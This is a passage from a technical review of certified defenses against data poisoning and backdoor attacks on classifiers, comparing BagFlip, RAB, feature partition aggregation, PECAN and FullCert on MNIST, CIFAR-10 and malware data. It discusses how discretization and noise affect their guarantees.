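|---|---|---|---|
| Quick formula in the BagFlip paper | 1.00% | 0.15% | 0% |
| Side-by-side comparison | 0.99% | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| Full Neyman–Pearson calculation | about 1.9% | 0.75% | 0.75% |

The quick formula wrongly implies that BagFlip is useless on real-valued features, because it divides by the logarithm of ρ/γ, which grows without limit as the number of values increases. The other two arguments show that BagFlip still gives a certificate, though it is less than half as large as the one for features with two values. This certificate also shrinks quickly when the attacker can change more features. With two changed features per example, it falls to 0.62%, hardly better than plain bagging.

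Zhang and colleagues' experiments on black-and-white MNIST images show how much the flips can add when each pixel has only two possible values. The table gives certified accuracy in percent against an attacker who may change one pixel in each poisoned image.

| Poisoned share | Bagging, k = 100 | Bagging, k = 80 | BagFlip, ρ = 0.9 | BagFlip, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.54 | 93.58 | 93.62 | 90.72 |
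| 0.5% | 66.84 | 71.11 | 75.95 | 73.94 |
| 1.0% | 0 | 0 | 27.73 | 46.20 |
| 1.5% | 0 | 0 | 4.02 | 33.39 |
| 2.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.23 |
| 2.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.07 |

Zhang and colleagues included the second version of bagging to make the comparison fair. Noise and smaller subsamples both lower accuracy on clean data, so they reduced k to 80 to match the accuracy of BagFlip with ρ = 0.9. That version of BagFlip still certified more than bagging at poisoned shares of 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.5%, and neither certified anything at 2.0% and above. BagFlip's advantage therefore doesn't come only from giving up some accuracy.

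More noise lowers the share of certified test images by a few points when there is little poisoning and raises it when there is more. At a poisoned share of 2.5%, or 1,500 images, the version with ρ = 0.8 could still certify about one test image in twenty. The side-by-side argument can't certify any image beyond a poisoned share of about 1.1%, even when 1,000 models vote unanimously.

The ranking reverses when the attacker can change the poisoned images without limit, even for the two versions with matched accuracy. At a poisoned share of 0.53%, bagging with k = 80 certified 68.11% of the test images, while BagFlip with ρ = 0.9 certified 56.65%. Random flips are very unlikely to hide the change when an attacker can alter an entire image, so they reduce the models' accuracy with almost no benefit.

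### Is discretization logically necessary?

Lorenz and colleagues describe BagFlip as a method for discretized features, which is accurate for attacks on features but not for attacks on labels. For label attacks, BagFlip flips only the labels, so K is the number of other classes and the features can take any values. Zhang and colleagues therefore did not discretize the features in their label experiments.

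With ρ = 0.95, this version classified 89.2% of MNIST test images correctly. When the attacker could change 0.83% of the training labels, its certified accuracy was 38.9%, compared with less than 20% for LabelFlip, an earlier defense against such attacks. Plain bagging did better than both. A label is a single value, so an attacker who may change one value per example can already change the label to anything, and the defense's own label flipping only makes the models less accurate.

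For attacks on features, the Neyman–Pearson argument requires finitely many groups of outcomes, each with a constant likelihood ratio, but Lee and colleagues point out that a group may contain infinitely many outcomes. They demonstrate this on real-valued inputs by adding noise drawn uniformly from between −w and w to every feature. The possible noisy versions of the clean input fill a box, as do those of the attacked input. The ratio is 1 where the boxes overlap, infinite in the rest of the clean box, and zero in the rest of the attacked box.

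The resulting certificate is valid but weak. For a vote share of 0.95, it covers changes that total at most 0.9w across all features. If every pixel of an MNIST image may change, the limit per pixel is only about 0.0015w.

BagFlip's own noise could similarly replace a feature with a random number from the feature's range, instead of choosing among K values. The noisy feature would then equal the clean value, the attacker's value or some third value, with ratios of infinity, zero and 1 respectively. There would still be finitely many groups, so the proof would still hold and give the bounds for infinitely many values calculated above. Those bounds have some use against trigger-less attacks, but against changes to the test input they require so much noise that the models would probably lose most of their accuracy.

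BagFlip's weakness comes from the kind of noise it uses. Its random replacement ignores distance, so a temperature of 38.2 is no more likely to become 38.3 than 41. Gaussian noise, by contrast, mostly produces values close to the original. Two similar temperatures then have many noisy versions in common, so the votes on one limit how different the votes on the other can be.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses this property to certify predictions against backdoor attacks without discretizing. The paper describes earlier certificates for joint changes to training and test data, including BagFlip's, as limited to particular attacks and to discrete features. One of its methods combines Deep Partition Aggregation with Gaussian noise on the test input. The partition limits the number of models that poisoned training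 data can affect, and the noise limits how much changes to the test input can affect the other models' votes. The paper tests this combination on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Suppose an attacker can corrupt 10 of the 100 models in an ensemble, and the winner of two classes has 95% of the votes. By the paper's formula, the prediction then withstands any change to the test input with a Euclidean length of up to about 1.45 times the standard deviation of the noise, or 0.36 if the standard deviation is 0.25. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of length 1, so this certificate does not cover the one-pixel attack for which BagFlip was designed. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.01 is a change of length 0.28, so the certificate covers that attack, which BagFlip's limit excludes.

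## What happens to a certificate when real-valued data are discretized?

BagFlip's certificate covers the binned data. The guarantee carries over in full to the owner's original real-valued data if the attacker can change only a few features per example and the owner fixes the bin edges in advance. It can fail if the owner calculates the edges from the training data, and it usually fails if the attacker can shift every feature slightly.

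### Fixed edges and a few changed features

Let b be the function that replaces each value in a row with its bin number. The bin edges are fixed if the owner chooses them without looking at the training data. For example, a doctor's fever threshold of 38 degrees and the midpoint of a camera's brightness scale are fixed edges.

Suppose the attacker changes s features in each of r rows. Because b handles each feature separately, the other features in those rows stay in their bins, and the untouched rows don't change at all. The binned dataset b(D′) therefore differs from b(D) in at most r rows, and by at most s features in each. BagFlip's certificate covers every such dataset, so it proves that

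A(b(D′), b(x′)) = A(b(D), b(x)).

The certificate applies to the raw data, provided that binning counts as the first step of both training and prediction. It does not cover a model trained on the unbinned values.

The guarantee is conservative, because many changes to the raw data leave values in the same bins. With a single bin edge at 0.5, an attacker who lowers a value from 0.90 to 0.60 leaves it in the upper bin, but this still counts as one changed feature in the proof.

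Any preprocessing before binning must also handle features separately. If the owner first divides every value by the row's total, changing one value alters all the others in that row, and several may move to new bins.

### Edges calculated from the training data

Software often chooses bin edges by dividing the range between the smallest and largest values into equal parts. Suppose a table has 1,000 temperatures ranging from 36 to 40 degrees. With four bins, the edges are at 37, 38 and 39. If the attacker changes one reading to 400, the edges move to 127, 218 and 309, and the other 999 readings all fall into the lowest bin. Changing one raw row therefore changes the binned value of every other row with a reading above 37 degrees.

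Quantile edges, which put roughly equal numbers of rows into each bin, are less sensitive when all the values are different. With four bins, moving one value from the bottom of the ranking to the top shifts each of the three edges by one place, so at most three other rows change bins. The owner could allow for this by requiring a certificate that covers changes to four binned rows instead of one. If the attacker changes several columns, more rows can change bins, and the same row may do so in more than one column.

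Repeated values make quantiles much less safe. Suppose a table has 1,001 temperatures recorded to a tenth of a degree. Of these, 501 are 37.0 or higher and 500 are 36.9 or lower, including 250 that are exactly 36.9. The median is 37.0, and the owner puts every reading at or above the median into the upper bin. The attacker now changes one reading from 38.0 to 36.0. The median drops to 36.9, and all 250 readings of 36.9 move to the upper bin. Counting the changed row, 251 binned rows now differ, which is 25% of the table. Plain bagging with 100 examples per subsample can never certify a poisoned share above 0.69%.

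A moved bin edge can also affect the test input. If a new patient has a temperature of 36.9, the moved edge puts that reading in a different bin, even though the attacker never altered the reading. BagFlip adds no noise to the test input when it certifies against trigger-less attacks, so its proof doesn't cover this change.

The owner can avoid these problems by calculating the bin edges from a separate, trusted sample. With plain bagging or Deep Partition Aggregation, the owner can also calculate new edges within each subsample or part, as with the means and standard deviations used for rescaling. With BagFlip, calculating edges within each subsample preserves only the protection from subsampling, because a modified row in a subsample can move an edge and put clean rows into different bins. The number of changed features may then exceed the limit that the flipping proof assumes.

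Bin edges calculated from the features alone are safe when the attacker can change only labels. An owner who uses the labels to choose the edges loses this protection. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) applies the same reasoning to a different kind of preprocessing. Before certifying a model against label attacks, it compresses the features to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which ignores the labels, and it assumes that the features are clean.

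### Small changes to every feature

An ℓ∞ limit of ε allows the attacker to move every value by up to ε. Most values stay in their bins, but any value within ε of an edge can cross it. If d features are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each has m edges, the average number that can change bins is

d × 2ε × m.

For 784 features, ε = 0.01 and two bins, this gives 784 × 0.02 × 1, or about 16. Ten bins have nine edges, which raises the number to about 141. The table also shows the share of rows in which at least one feature can change bins, assuming the features are independent.

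| Features per row | ε | Bins | Average number of features that can change bins | Rows with at least one such feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.07 | 7.0% |
| 784 | 0.0001 | 2 | 0.16 | 14.5% |
| 784 | 0.01 | 2 | 16 | nearly 100% |
| 784 | 0.01 | 4 | 47 | nearly 100% |
| 784 | 0.01 | 10 | 141 | nearly 100% |

The pixels of real handwritten digits are mostly close to 0 or 1, so fewer of them can cross a bin edge at 0.5. But even eight changed pixels per image are too many for BagFlip's flips to help. When Zhang and colleagues tested the version with ρ = 0.8 on MNIST, its curve for eight changed pixels was almost the same as its curve for unlimited changes.

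The number of affected training examples is an even bigger problem. If the attacker can shift every value in every image, nearly all the training examples may change, but this version of BagFlip certified only about 5% of MNIST test images when 2.5% of the training examples were poisoned. More noise could in theory allow certification against that many changes. Suppose there are two classes, each model trains on 100 black-and-white images, and the winning class has 98.2% of the votes, the most that 1,000 unanimous models can establish under the MNIST settings. To certify a prediction when one pixel may change in every training image, the noise would have to flip about 45% of all pixels. With 16 changed pixels per image, it would have to flip almost 49%, which is close to the 50% at which a black-and-white image contains no information.

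The conversion can work when there are few features and the shifts are very small. In the first row of the table, only 0.8% of the data rows can change. The owner can count these by checking which values lie within ε of an edge. If no data row has more than one such value, an ℓ0 certificate for one changed feature in 0.8% of the data rows also covers the ℓ∞ attack on every data row. BagFlip can certify this, since it certified up to about 1.9% in the earlier example with 95% of the votes.

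The owner can get a stronger guarantee if there are gaps between the recorded values. Suppose a clinic records temperatures to a tenth of a degree and every bin edge lies midway between two possible readings, such as at 38.05. An error smaller than 0.05 degrees then can't move any reading into another bin. The binned training set stays the same, so every prediction is safe without any voting or noise.

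If the 256 brightness levels of a stored image run from 0 to 1, the midpoint of the scale is about 0.002 from the nearest level. Lorenz and colleagues' experiments on the digits 1 and 7 limited changes to 0.0001, so no allowed change could turn a black pixel white after binning at the midpoint. With a limit of ε = 0.01, pixels at six of the 256 levels could cross the midpoint.

### One large change as a box

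FullCert has the opposite difficulty because it starts from a range for each feature, and these ranges together form a box. A box matches an ℓ∞ limit exactly but an ℓ0 limit poorly.

Suppose the attacker may change one unknown feature of the row (0.20, 0.50, 0.90, 0.40) to any value between 0 and 1. Any of the four features could be the one that changes, so the smallest box that covers every option has to run from 0 to 1 in all four. That box also contains (1.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.75), where all four values have changed, so the calculation has to allow for an attacker who can replace the whole row.

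If the attacker may choose which row to change, every row needs such a box. The boxes then contain every possible set of training features, so the features no longer give the method any information about the classes.

A sound alternative is to consider each possible change separately. If one pixel can change in one of the 9,831 training images of the digits 1 and 7, there are 9,831 × 784 possibilities, or about 7.7 million. Each would need its own training run, in which only that pixel is given the full range of values. FullCert takes 2 seconds for one pass through these images, and Lorenz and colleagues allowed up to 100 passes. At 100 passes per run, the 7.7 million runs would take about 49 years on their computer, and allowing a second changed pixel would multiply the number of runs by several million.

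Binning the data before applying FullCert removes the uncertainty in some pixels and increases it in others. With an edge at 0.5, a pixel between 0.20 and 0.22 always falls into the lower bin, so its binned value is certain. A pixel between 0.49 and 0.51 could fall into either bin, so its range grows to cover both. In the example with 784 evenly spread pixels and ε = 0.01, about 16 pixels would have the full range and the rest would be known exactly. Lorenz and colleagues did not test whether this is easier to certify than 784 narrow ranges.

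### Comparisons between methods

Lorenz and colleagues plot each method under its own limit on the attacker, and the two plots also use different datasets. The FullCert plot shows certified accuracy on Two-Moons, a synthetic dataset of points in two interlocking half circles, when the attacker can move every coordinate by up to ε. The BagFlip plot uses published results for images of the digits 1 and 7, when the attacker can change one feature or the label in a given share of the images.

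Their appendix gives average results for FullCert on Two-Moons over ten training runs.

| ε | Certified accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.9% | 3.6 points |
| 0.001 | 82.2% | 4.4 points |
| 0.01 | 71.5% | 11.2 points |
| 0.1 | 36.7% | 14.8 points |

These figures suggest that little of the certificate would remain if every feature had its full range. Some training runs already failed to converge at ε = 0.1.

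Zhang and colleagues report BagFlip's results against backdoor attacks on the digits 1 and 7. The attacker may change one feature or the label of each poisoned example, and one feature of the test input. With ρ = 0.95, certified accuracy was 60% when 0.5% of the training examples were poisoned and zero when 1% were. With ρ = 0.9, the corresponding figures were 46% and 4%.

The difference in limits is the most serious of the five reasons Lorenz and colleagues give for not comparing the methods directly. The other four are the certainty of the guarantee, the number of models, the use of an ensemble instead of a single model, and the need for bins. A user could weigh those four against certified accuracy if both methods faced the same attack. Lorenz and colleagues later compared two bound-based methods under the same attack. At ε = 0.01, the MIBP-Cert paper lists 71.5% for FullCert and 69.0%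 for the method from *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. The difference is small compared with the variation between FullCert's runs.

Zhang and colleagues compare their method with RAB, which adds Gaussian noise to real-valued features and certifies against changes within an ℓ2 limit. They treat an ℓ2 limit of 1 as equivalent to one changed feature because all values lie between 0 and 1. Changing one feature stays within that limit, but so does shifting all 784 pixels by 0.035, a change with an ℓ2 length of 0.98. The two limits are equivalent only if every value is exactly 0 or 1, as in a black-and-white image.

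On the digits 0 and 1, with 1.5% of the data poisoned, certified accuracy was 96.5% for BagFlip with ρ = 0.8 and zero for RAB. This shows that BagFlip gives much stronger certificates against one-pixel attacks. But RAB's certificate covers many more attacks, so its low score doesn't show that it is worse at certifying small shifts.

### What binning costs

Zhang and colleagues used only two or four bins per feature, and the BagFlip paper doesn't explain how they chose the edges. The certificates are valid for the binned data however the edges were chosen, but they may not apply to the original malware features unless the edges were fixed.

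A pixel with 256 levels takes 8 bits to store, and a black-and-white pixel takes one. Binning pixels into black and white therefore reduces an MNIST image from 6,272 bits to 784. Using four categories per colour value reduces a CIFAR-10 photograph from 24,576 bits to 6,144. Each file in the Contagio malware dataset becomes a list of 135 zeros and ones. These figures overstate the loss of useful information, because many of the discarded bits don't help a model tell the classes apart.

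The effect on accuracy is harder to determine. Only Zhang and colleagues directly compared bagging on original and discretized data, and they reported curves without numbers. Bagging was nearly 95% accurate on black-and-white MNIST images, so most digits remain recognizable. On EMBER, the larger malware dataset, it classified 82.65% of the files correctly with two categories per feature. Both figures also reflect the effect of training each model on a small subsample, so they don't isolate the effect of binning.

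A comparison with RAB, which doesn't need bins, offers some indirect evidence about the effect of binning. On two classes of CIFAR-10, BagFlip with ρ = 0.8 classified 73.1% of the images correctly, and RAB classified 73.3%. The methods also add different kinds of noise, so the similar results show only that BagFlip's combination of bins and flips was no more harmful here than RAB's Gaussian noise.

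Binning is likely to reduce accuracy more when there are few features. An image made of 784 black and white pixels still shows the shape of a digit. In Two-Moons, each point has two coordinates, so two bins per coordinate leave only four possible inputs, too few for a model to follow the curved boundary between the classes. Ten bins per coordinate would allow 100 inputs, but they would also weaken BagFlip's bound and give each coordinate nine bin edges that a small shift could cross.

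## Can an ensemble certify small feature changes without discretizing?

Three published ensemble methods can certify small changes to real-valued features without discretizing them. RAB adds Gaussian noise to the training data and certifies against changes whose total size stays within a limit. Feature partition aggregation trains each model on different columns of the table and certifies against changes to a limited number of columns. PECAN trains each model on different rows, then checks each model separately against changes to the test input. Of the three, only RAB can certify a slight shift in every training value, and the shift it allows shrinks as the dataset grows.

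### Gaussian noise on the training data

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) takes a technique for protecting test inputs and adapts it to the training set. The owner makes many copies of the training data and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of every example, but not to the labels. The owner then trains one model on each copy and takes a vote.

Suppose the attacker changes the features of training example i by a vector δᵢ with Euclidean length ‖δᵢ‖. Let p_A be a lower limit for the winner's share of the vote and p_B an upper limit for the runner-up's. The changes cannot alter the prediction if

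√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²) < (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, as BagFlip's does. Each noisy training set is a point in a space with one dimension for every value in the table. The noisy copies of the clean data form a round cloud, and those of the poisoned data form an identical cloud around a different centre. The left side of the condition is the distance between the two centres. Only a point's position along the line between the centres helps tell which cloud it came from, so the proof only has to compare two bell curves. With two classes and a distance of L, the winning class keeps a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − L/σ). If σ is 0.5 and p_A is 0.99, a distance of 0.5 lowers this share to 91% at worst.

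With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the total length must stay below 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. The attacker can divide this length among examples in any way. For instance, one example can move by 1.16, or 135 examples can each move by 0.1, because 0.1 × √135 is just under the limit.

Weber and colleagues also derive a condition for uniform noise, but its guarantee is much weaker. With the same standard deviation and vote shares, it covers only 11 examples if the attacker changes one feature of each by 0.1.

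Like bagging's certificate, RAB's proves only that A(D′, x′) = A(D, x′) when the attacker also changes the test input. A more general theorem in the RAB paper allows random noise on the test input too. If that noise has the same standard deviation as the training noise, changing the test input counts as changing one more example, and the budget covers 134 poisoned examples plus the test input.

Weber and colleagues do add noise to the test input, but they do so because models trained on noisy images perform poorly on clean ones. Each model adds its own fixed noise pattern, calculated from a hash of the model file, to every input it classifies. On ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, this raised certified accuracy for small changes from about 20% to about 80%. Because the pattern is fixed, it gives no guarantee against changes to the test input.

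The certificate also doesn't cover changes to the labels. A typical backdoor attacker adds a trigger to some training images and gives them a wrong label. RAB's proof compares training with and without the triggers, but uses the attacker's labels in both cases.

### How the limit shrinks in high dimensions

If a faulty thermometer shifts every row of the training set, bagging cannot certify any prediction, but RAB can if the shift is small enough. When all n × d values in the training set move by ε, the L2 norm of the change is ε × √(nd). The next table shows the largest ε that fits within the budget of 1.16, for features scaled to between 0 and 1.

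| Training set | Number of values | Largest certified shift in every value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rows with 4 features | 4,000 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 rows with 100 features | 100,000 | 0.0037 |
| 9,831 images of the digits 1 and 7 | 7.7 million | 0.00042 |
| All 60,000 MNIST training images | 47 million | 0.00017 |

For the digits 1 and 7, this limit is about four times the 0.0001 that Lorenz and colleagues tested with FullCert. The comparison is only theoretical, because the table assumes that 99% of the models still agree after training on very noisy images.

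In the BagFlip paper, Zhang and colleagues call RAB's certificates "practically ineffective due to the curse of dimensionality". For example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves each 784-pixel image a Euclidean distance of about 14, but the resulting certificate covers a total distance of 1.16 for the whole training set. Doubling the noise doubles the certified distance if the vote stays the same, but makes the digits harder to recognize.

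Training more models raises the budget only slowly. Weber and colleagues used 1,000 models for MNIST and accepted an error rate of 0.1%. With these settings, even a unanimous vote establishes only that the share is at least 99.3%, which limits the budget to about 1.23 when σ is 0.5. With 10,000 unanimous models, the limit would be about 1.60. Such a ceiling would explain why certified accuracy in their experiments suddenly drops to zero beyond a certain length.

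### The comparison with BagFlip

Turning a pixel from black to white is a change of length 1. A budget of 1.23 covers one such change in the whole training set but not two, which have a combined length of √2, or about 1.41. This explains why RAB certified nothing when Zhang and colleagues compared it with BagFlip on the digits 0 and 1, with one feature changed in 1.5% of the training examples. On two classes of CIFAR-10, RAB certified nothing at any share of poisoned examples.

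MNIST has 12,665 training images of these two digits, so 1.5% is 190 images. Turning one pixel from black to white in each changes the training set by a Euclidean distance of √190, or 13.8. To certify predictions against this change with 1,000 unanimous models, RAB would need noise with a standard deviation above 5, on pixels that range from 0 to 1.

The two methods' limits match only for black-and-white images. With real-valued pixels, a certificate for changes with a total L2 length of 13.8 would also cover an attacker who shifts every pixel of all 12,665 images by 0.004, which is far more than BagFlip can certify.

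The comparison also mixes the effect of the noise with the effect of subsampling. In RAB, every model trains on all the poisoned examples, so the noise has to hide 190 changes at once. A model that trains on a random subsample of 100 images sees 1.5 poisoned ones on average, so it needs much less noise. Rose and Oprea's 2026 framework, which combines bagging with Gaussian noise, keeps this advantage without requiring bins.

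### What RAB certified in its own tests

Weber and colleagues tested much weaker triggers, each with a length of 0.1. The triggers changed one or four pixels, or blended a faint pattern into the whole image. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on only 0.1% of the training images, which is 60 images for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. The certificates cover only those images, not the pretraining data.

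Compared with an ordinary network, RAB lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.7% to 92.6% on MNIST and from about 60% to 57% on CIFAR-10. To measure certified accuracy, Weber and colleagues counted only the triggered test images that had fooled an ordinary network. RAB certified correct predictions for 23% to 25% of these images on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for 9% to 16% on ImageNette. The kind of trigger made little difference on MNIST and CIFAR-10, as expected, since the certificate depends only on the trigger's length.

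The limited number of models and the conservative proof explain only part of the shortfall. For one-pixel triggers on MNIST, RAB classified 41.2% of the counted images correctly and certified 23.5%, so wrong predictions account for more of the shortfall than missing certificates do.

The RAB paper also reports a test on Spambase, a table of 4,601 e-mails with 57 features based on word counts. The test used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new e-mail the most common label among the three most similar training e-mails. For this kind of classifier, an algorithm can calculate the vote over all possible noise exactly, in polynomial time, without training an ensemble. It sorts the distances between e-mails into 200 levels, but the features themselves stay real-valued. The classifier was 98.4% accurate on clean e-mails, and its certified accuracy was between 33% and 42% on e-mails that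 had fooled the ordinary version.

### One model for each group of columns

An ensemble that does not rely on random flips can also certify an ℓ0 limit on real-valued features. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) introduced feature partition aggregation (FPA), which divides the table's columns into non-overlapping groups and trains one model on each group. Each model is trained on all the rows and labels but uses only its own columns, both in training and at test time.

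Suppose a table has 63 columns and the owner splits them among 21 models, three columns each. If 16 models vote for the winner and 5 for the runner-up, an attacker who controls five columns can change at most five votes, which leaves the winner ahead 11 to 10. In general, the prediction cannot change if the number of columns the attacker controls is at most half the winner's lead, rounded down after an adjustment for ties. This guarantee is deterministic and holds for changes of any size, so the columns can contain temperatures, blood groups or any other data.

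The attacker may change a controlled column in every training row and in the test input. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a sensor network in which each column comes from a different sensor, so an attacker who takes over one sensor can alter part of every row. FPA counts this as one changed feature, while a method that counts changed rows has to treat the entire training set as poisoned.

FPA does less well if the changes are in different columns. BagFlip's limit of one feature per example allows the attacker to choose a different pixel in each image. If the attacker changes one pixel in each of 100 images, each in a different position, FPA counts 100 changed features. If every column has a small error, every model's vote may be affected, and FPA can then certify nothing.

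Rescaling and binning are safer with FPA than with bagging. If the owner calculates a column's mean, standard deviation or bin edges from all the rows, a poisoned value in that column affects only the model that uses that column. Methods that mix columns, such as principal component analysis, would break the guarantee because one changed column could affect every model. The owner must also choose the feature groups without using values that the attacker could have altered. The main certificate assumes that the labels are clean, but an extension in the paper's supplement covers altered labels.

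Hammoudeh and Lowd compared FPA with randomized ablation, which hides most features of the test input at random and takes a vote over many such copies. FPA's median certificate was larger on all four datasets, even though it also covers changes to the training data, while randomized ablation covers only changes to the test input.

| Dataset | FPA: median number of changed features | Randomized ablation: median number of changed features |
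|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 10 |
| MNIST | 12 | 10 |
| Weather | 4 | 1 |
| Ames | 3 | 1 |

FPA's strength with several classes comes partly from its option to hold a run-off, in which every model chooses between the two leading classes. In a simple vote, models that choose a third class contribute nothing to the certificate. To change the result of a run-off, an attacker must either push the winner out of the top two or get another class into the run-off and make it win there. The certificate is the number of columns needed for the easier of these two attacks. In the paper's four-model example, the simple vote certifies nothing, while the run-off tolerates one changed feature.

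### Combining votes with certificates for the test input

A year after publishing BagFlip, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) proposed *PECAN*, a method that needs neither flips nor bins. It uses a hash to divide the training examples among many networks, as in Deep Partition Aggregation. For each test input, an existing verification tool checks whether each network's prediction holds under all allowed changes to that input. Networks whose predictions it cannot certify abstain.

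Most of the experiments used CROWN-IBP, which uses bound propagation to limit how far a network's output can move. Zhang and colleagues also train the networks with it, because this makes more of their predictions certifiable. During both training and certification, CROWN-IBP treats the network's current weights as known numbers and bounds only the effect of changes to the input, so it doesn't have to follow the effect of poisoned data through the training steps. It can handle real-valued inputs because it starts from a range for each feature.

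Let N₁ be the number of networks with a certified vote for the winner, N₂ the number with a certified vote for the runner-up, and N₃ the number that abstain. PECAN's prediction withstands

⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t)/2⌋

insertions and deletions, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose there are two classes and 101 networks, with 81 certified votes for the winner, 8 for the runner-up and 12 abstentions. A trigger in the test input might make all 12 abstaining networks vote for the runner-up, so the worst-case count is 81 to 20. Each insertion or deletion used to poison the training data can then switch one more vote, and after 30 of them the winner still leads by 51 to 50. Editing an example counts as one deletion and one insertion, so the certificate covers 15 edits.

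PECAN proves that A(D′, x′) = A(D, x), a guarantee that neither plain bagging nor RAB gives. The limits on training and test changes can be of different kinds. The attacker may change the 15 training examples in any way, while the test input may have, for example, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01 on each feature. Like bagging, PECAN certifies nothing if every training row has shifted slightly.

An ℓ0 limit on the test input requires more care, because a box that covers every possible one-feature change also contains changes to all features. A verification tool can avoid much of this excess at a network's first layer, where each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If only one feature can change, anywhere between 0 and 1, the sum changes by at most the largest absolute weight, whereas the box allows a change as large as the sum of all the absolute weights.

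### What PECAN certified

Zhang and colleagues compared PECAN with BagFlip against backdoor attackers who could change one feature per example. On MNIST, PECAN with 3,000 networks matched BagFlip's accuracy on clean data and had higher certified accuracy at every poisoned share. With 600 networks, PECAN did better than BagFlip only up to a poisoned share of 0.23%, and with 1,200 networks only up to 0.42%.

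The advantage was larger on CIFAR-10 and on EMBER, the malware dataset. BagFlip can flip 20% of the pixels in MNIST images, but on these two datasets the team had to reduce the flips to 5% to keep the models accurate, and the certificates became weak. PECAN adds no noise to the training data. It also computes certificates with only the formula above, whereas BagFlip took eight hours to prepare its lookup table for MNIST.

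An experiment on EMBER shows why a defense may need guarantees for both training data and test inputs. Zhang and colleagues ran a known attack that poisons 0.1% of the training files and alters three of the 2,351 features in each malware file. The attack succeeds if the defense classifies a file correctly without the trigger but misclassifies it, rather than abstaining, when the trigger is present.

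| Defense | Attack succeeds | Correct on malware with trigger | Abstains on malware with trigger | Correct on clean test files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.16% | 32.84% | – | 98.37% |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 33.91% | 41.89% | 24.20% | 79.06% |
| CROWN-IBP alone | 6.64% | 28.87% | 64.49% | 62.04% |
| FPA | 0.72% | 34.28% | 65.00% | 76.41% |
| PECAN | 2.19% | 29.46% | 68.35% | 42.44% |

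Deep Partition Aggregation limits the effect of the poisoned files but offers no guarantee against the trigger, and a third of the attacks succeeded against it. PECAN stopped almost all of them, mostly by abstaining. The 2.19% that succeeded are consistent with its proof, since a certified prediction can still be wrong.

PECAN abstains so often because it requires so many of its networks to agree. EMBER has 600,000 training files, so poisoning 0.1% of them means 600 edits, or 1,200 insertions and deletions. With 3,000 networks, the winning label then needs a lead of at least 2,400 votes, so at least 2,700 networks must give the same certified answer, even though each has learned from only about 200 files.

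FPA did better than PECAN on every measure in this experiment. The attack always alters the same few features, which is the kind of change FPA handles best. Each FPA model can also learn from all 600,000 files.

The order reversed when Zhang and colleagues tested attacks that place a patch on an image. On two classes of CIFAR-10, the patch covered 8 × 8 pixels. FPA needs a lead of at least 128 votes to withstand 64 changed pixels, so they used 256 models. Each model used only four pixels and predicted little better than chance, and FPA abstained on every image. PECAN, with a verification tool designed for patches, reduced the attack's success rate from 95.54% to 0.87%, but it abstained on 77% of the images with a patch. On MNIST, the setting they chose for PECAN made it equivalent to Deep Partition Aggregation, so its good results there came from partitioning alone.

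Later work divides the task as PECAN does but uses different methods for the parts. The 2026 method that combines Deep Partition Aggregation with Gaussian noise on the test input replaces PECAN's bound propagation with a vote over noisy copies of that input. For graphs, *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) gives deterministic guarantees against changes to links, nodes and node features.

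## How does bound propagation certify training on real-valued data?

Bound propagation does the arithmetic of training with ranges instead of single numbers. A range suits a real-valued feature because its two endpoints represent the infinitely many values between them. Unlike BagFlip's proof, the calculation doesn't depend on how many values a feature can take.

The method can also certify a slight shift in every row. Unlike RAB's limit, the certified shift need not shrink as the table grows, because each value has its own range and a training step averages over many examples. The average of 1,000 ranges is only as wide as a typical one, so adding rows does not in itself reduce the certified shift, although adding training steps does.

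### Arithmetic with ranges

Training a neural network consists mostly of additions, subtractions and multiplications, plus a few simple functions. Interval arithmetic has a rule for each.

| Operation | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d] | [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7] |
| Subtraction | [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c] | [3, 5] − [1, 2] = [1, 4] |
| Multiplication | The smallest and largest of ac, ad, bc and bd | [−1, 2] × [3, 5] = [−5, 10] |
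| ReLU | [max(0, a), max(0, b)] | ReLU of [−1, 2] = [0, 2] |

ReLU is a function inside many neural networks that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It never decreases, so its values at the lower and upper limits of its input are the limits of its output. The same is true of any function that never decreases, and for one that never increases, the two limits swap.

Each rule gives a range that contains every possible result, so a long chain of such steps is still sound. But the rules treat all ranges as unrelated. If x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, then x − x is always zero, yet the subtraction rule gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because it allows the first x to be 1.1 while the second is 0.9. Most of the over-approximation in bound propagation comes from treating related values as unrelated.

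### From training data to prediction

FullCert first turns each training example into a box, with every feature ranging from ε below its recorded value to ε above it. The forward pass, which computes the network's outputs, then multiplies these ranges by the weights, adds constants and applies ReLU, layer by layer. The weights are known exactly in the first training step but are ranges after that, so each layer then multiplies ranges by ranges. Test-time certification avoids this because a finished model's weights are fixed.

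To multiply whole matrices quickly, Lorenz and colleagues use an algorithm by Siegfried Rump that stores each range as a centre m and a radius r. The centre of the product is the product of the centres, and its radius is

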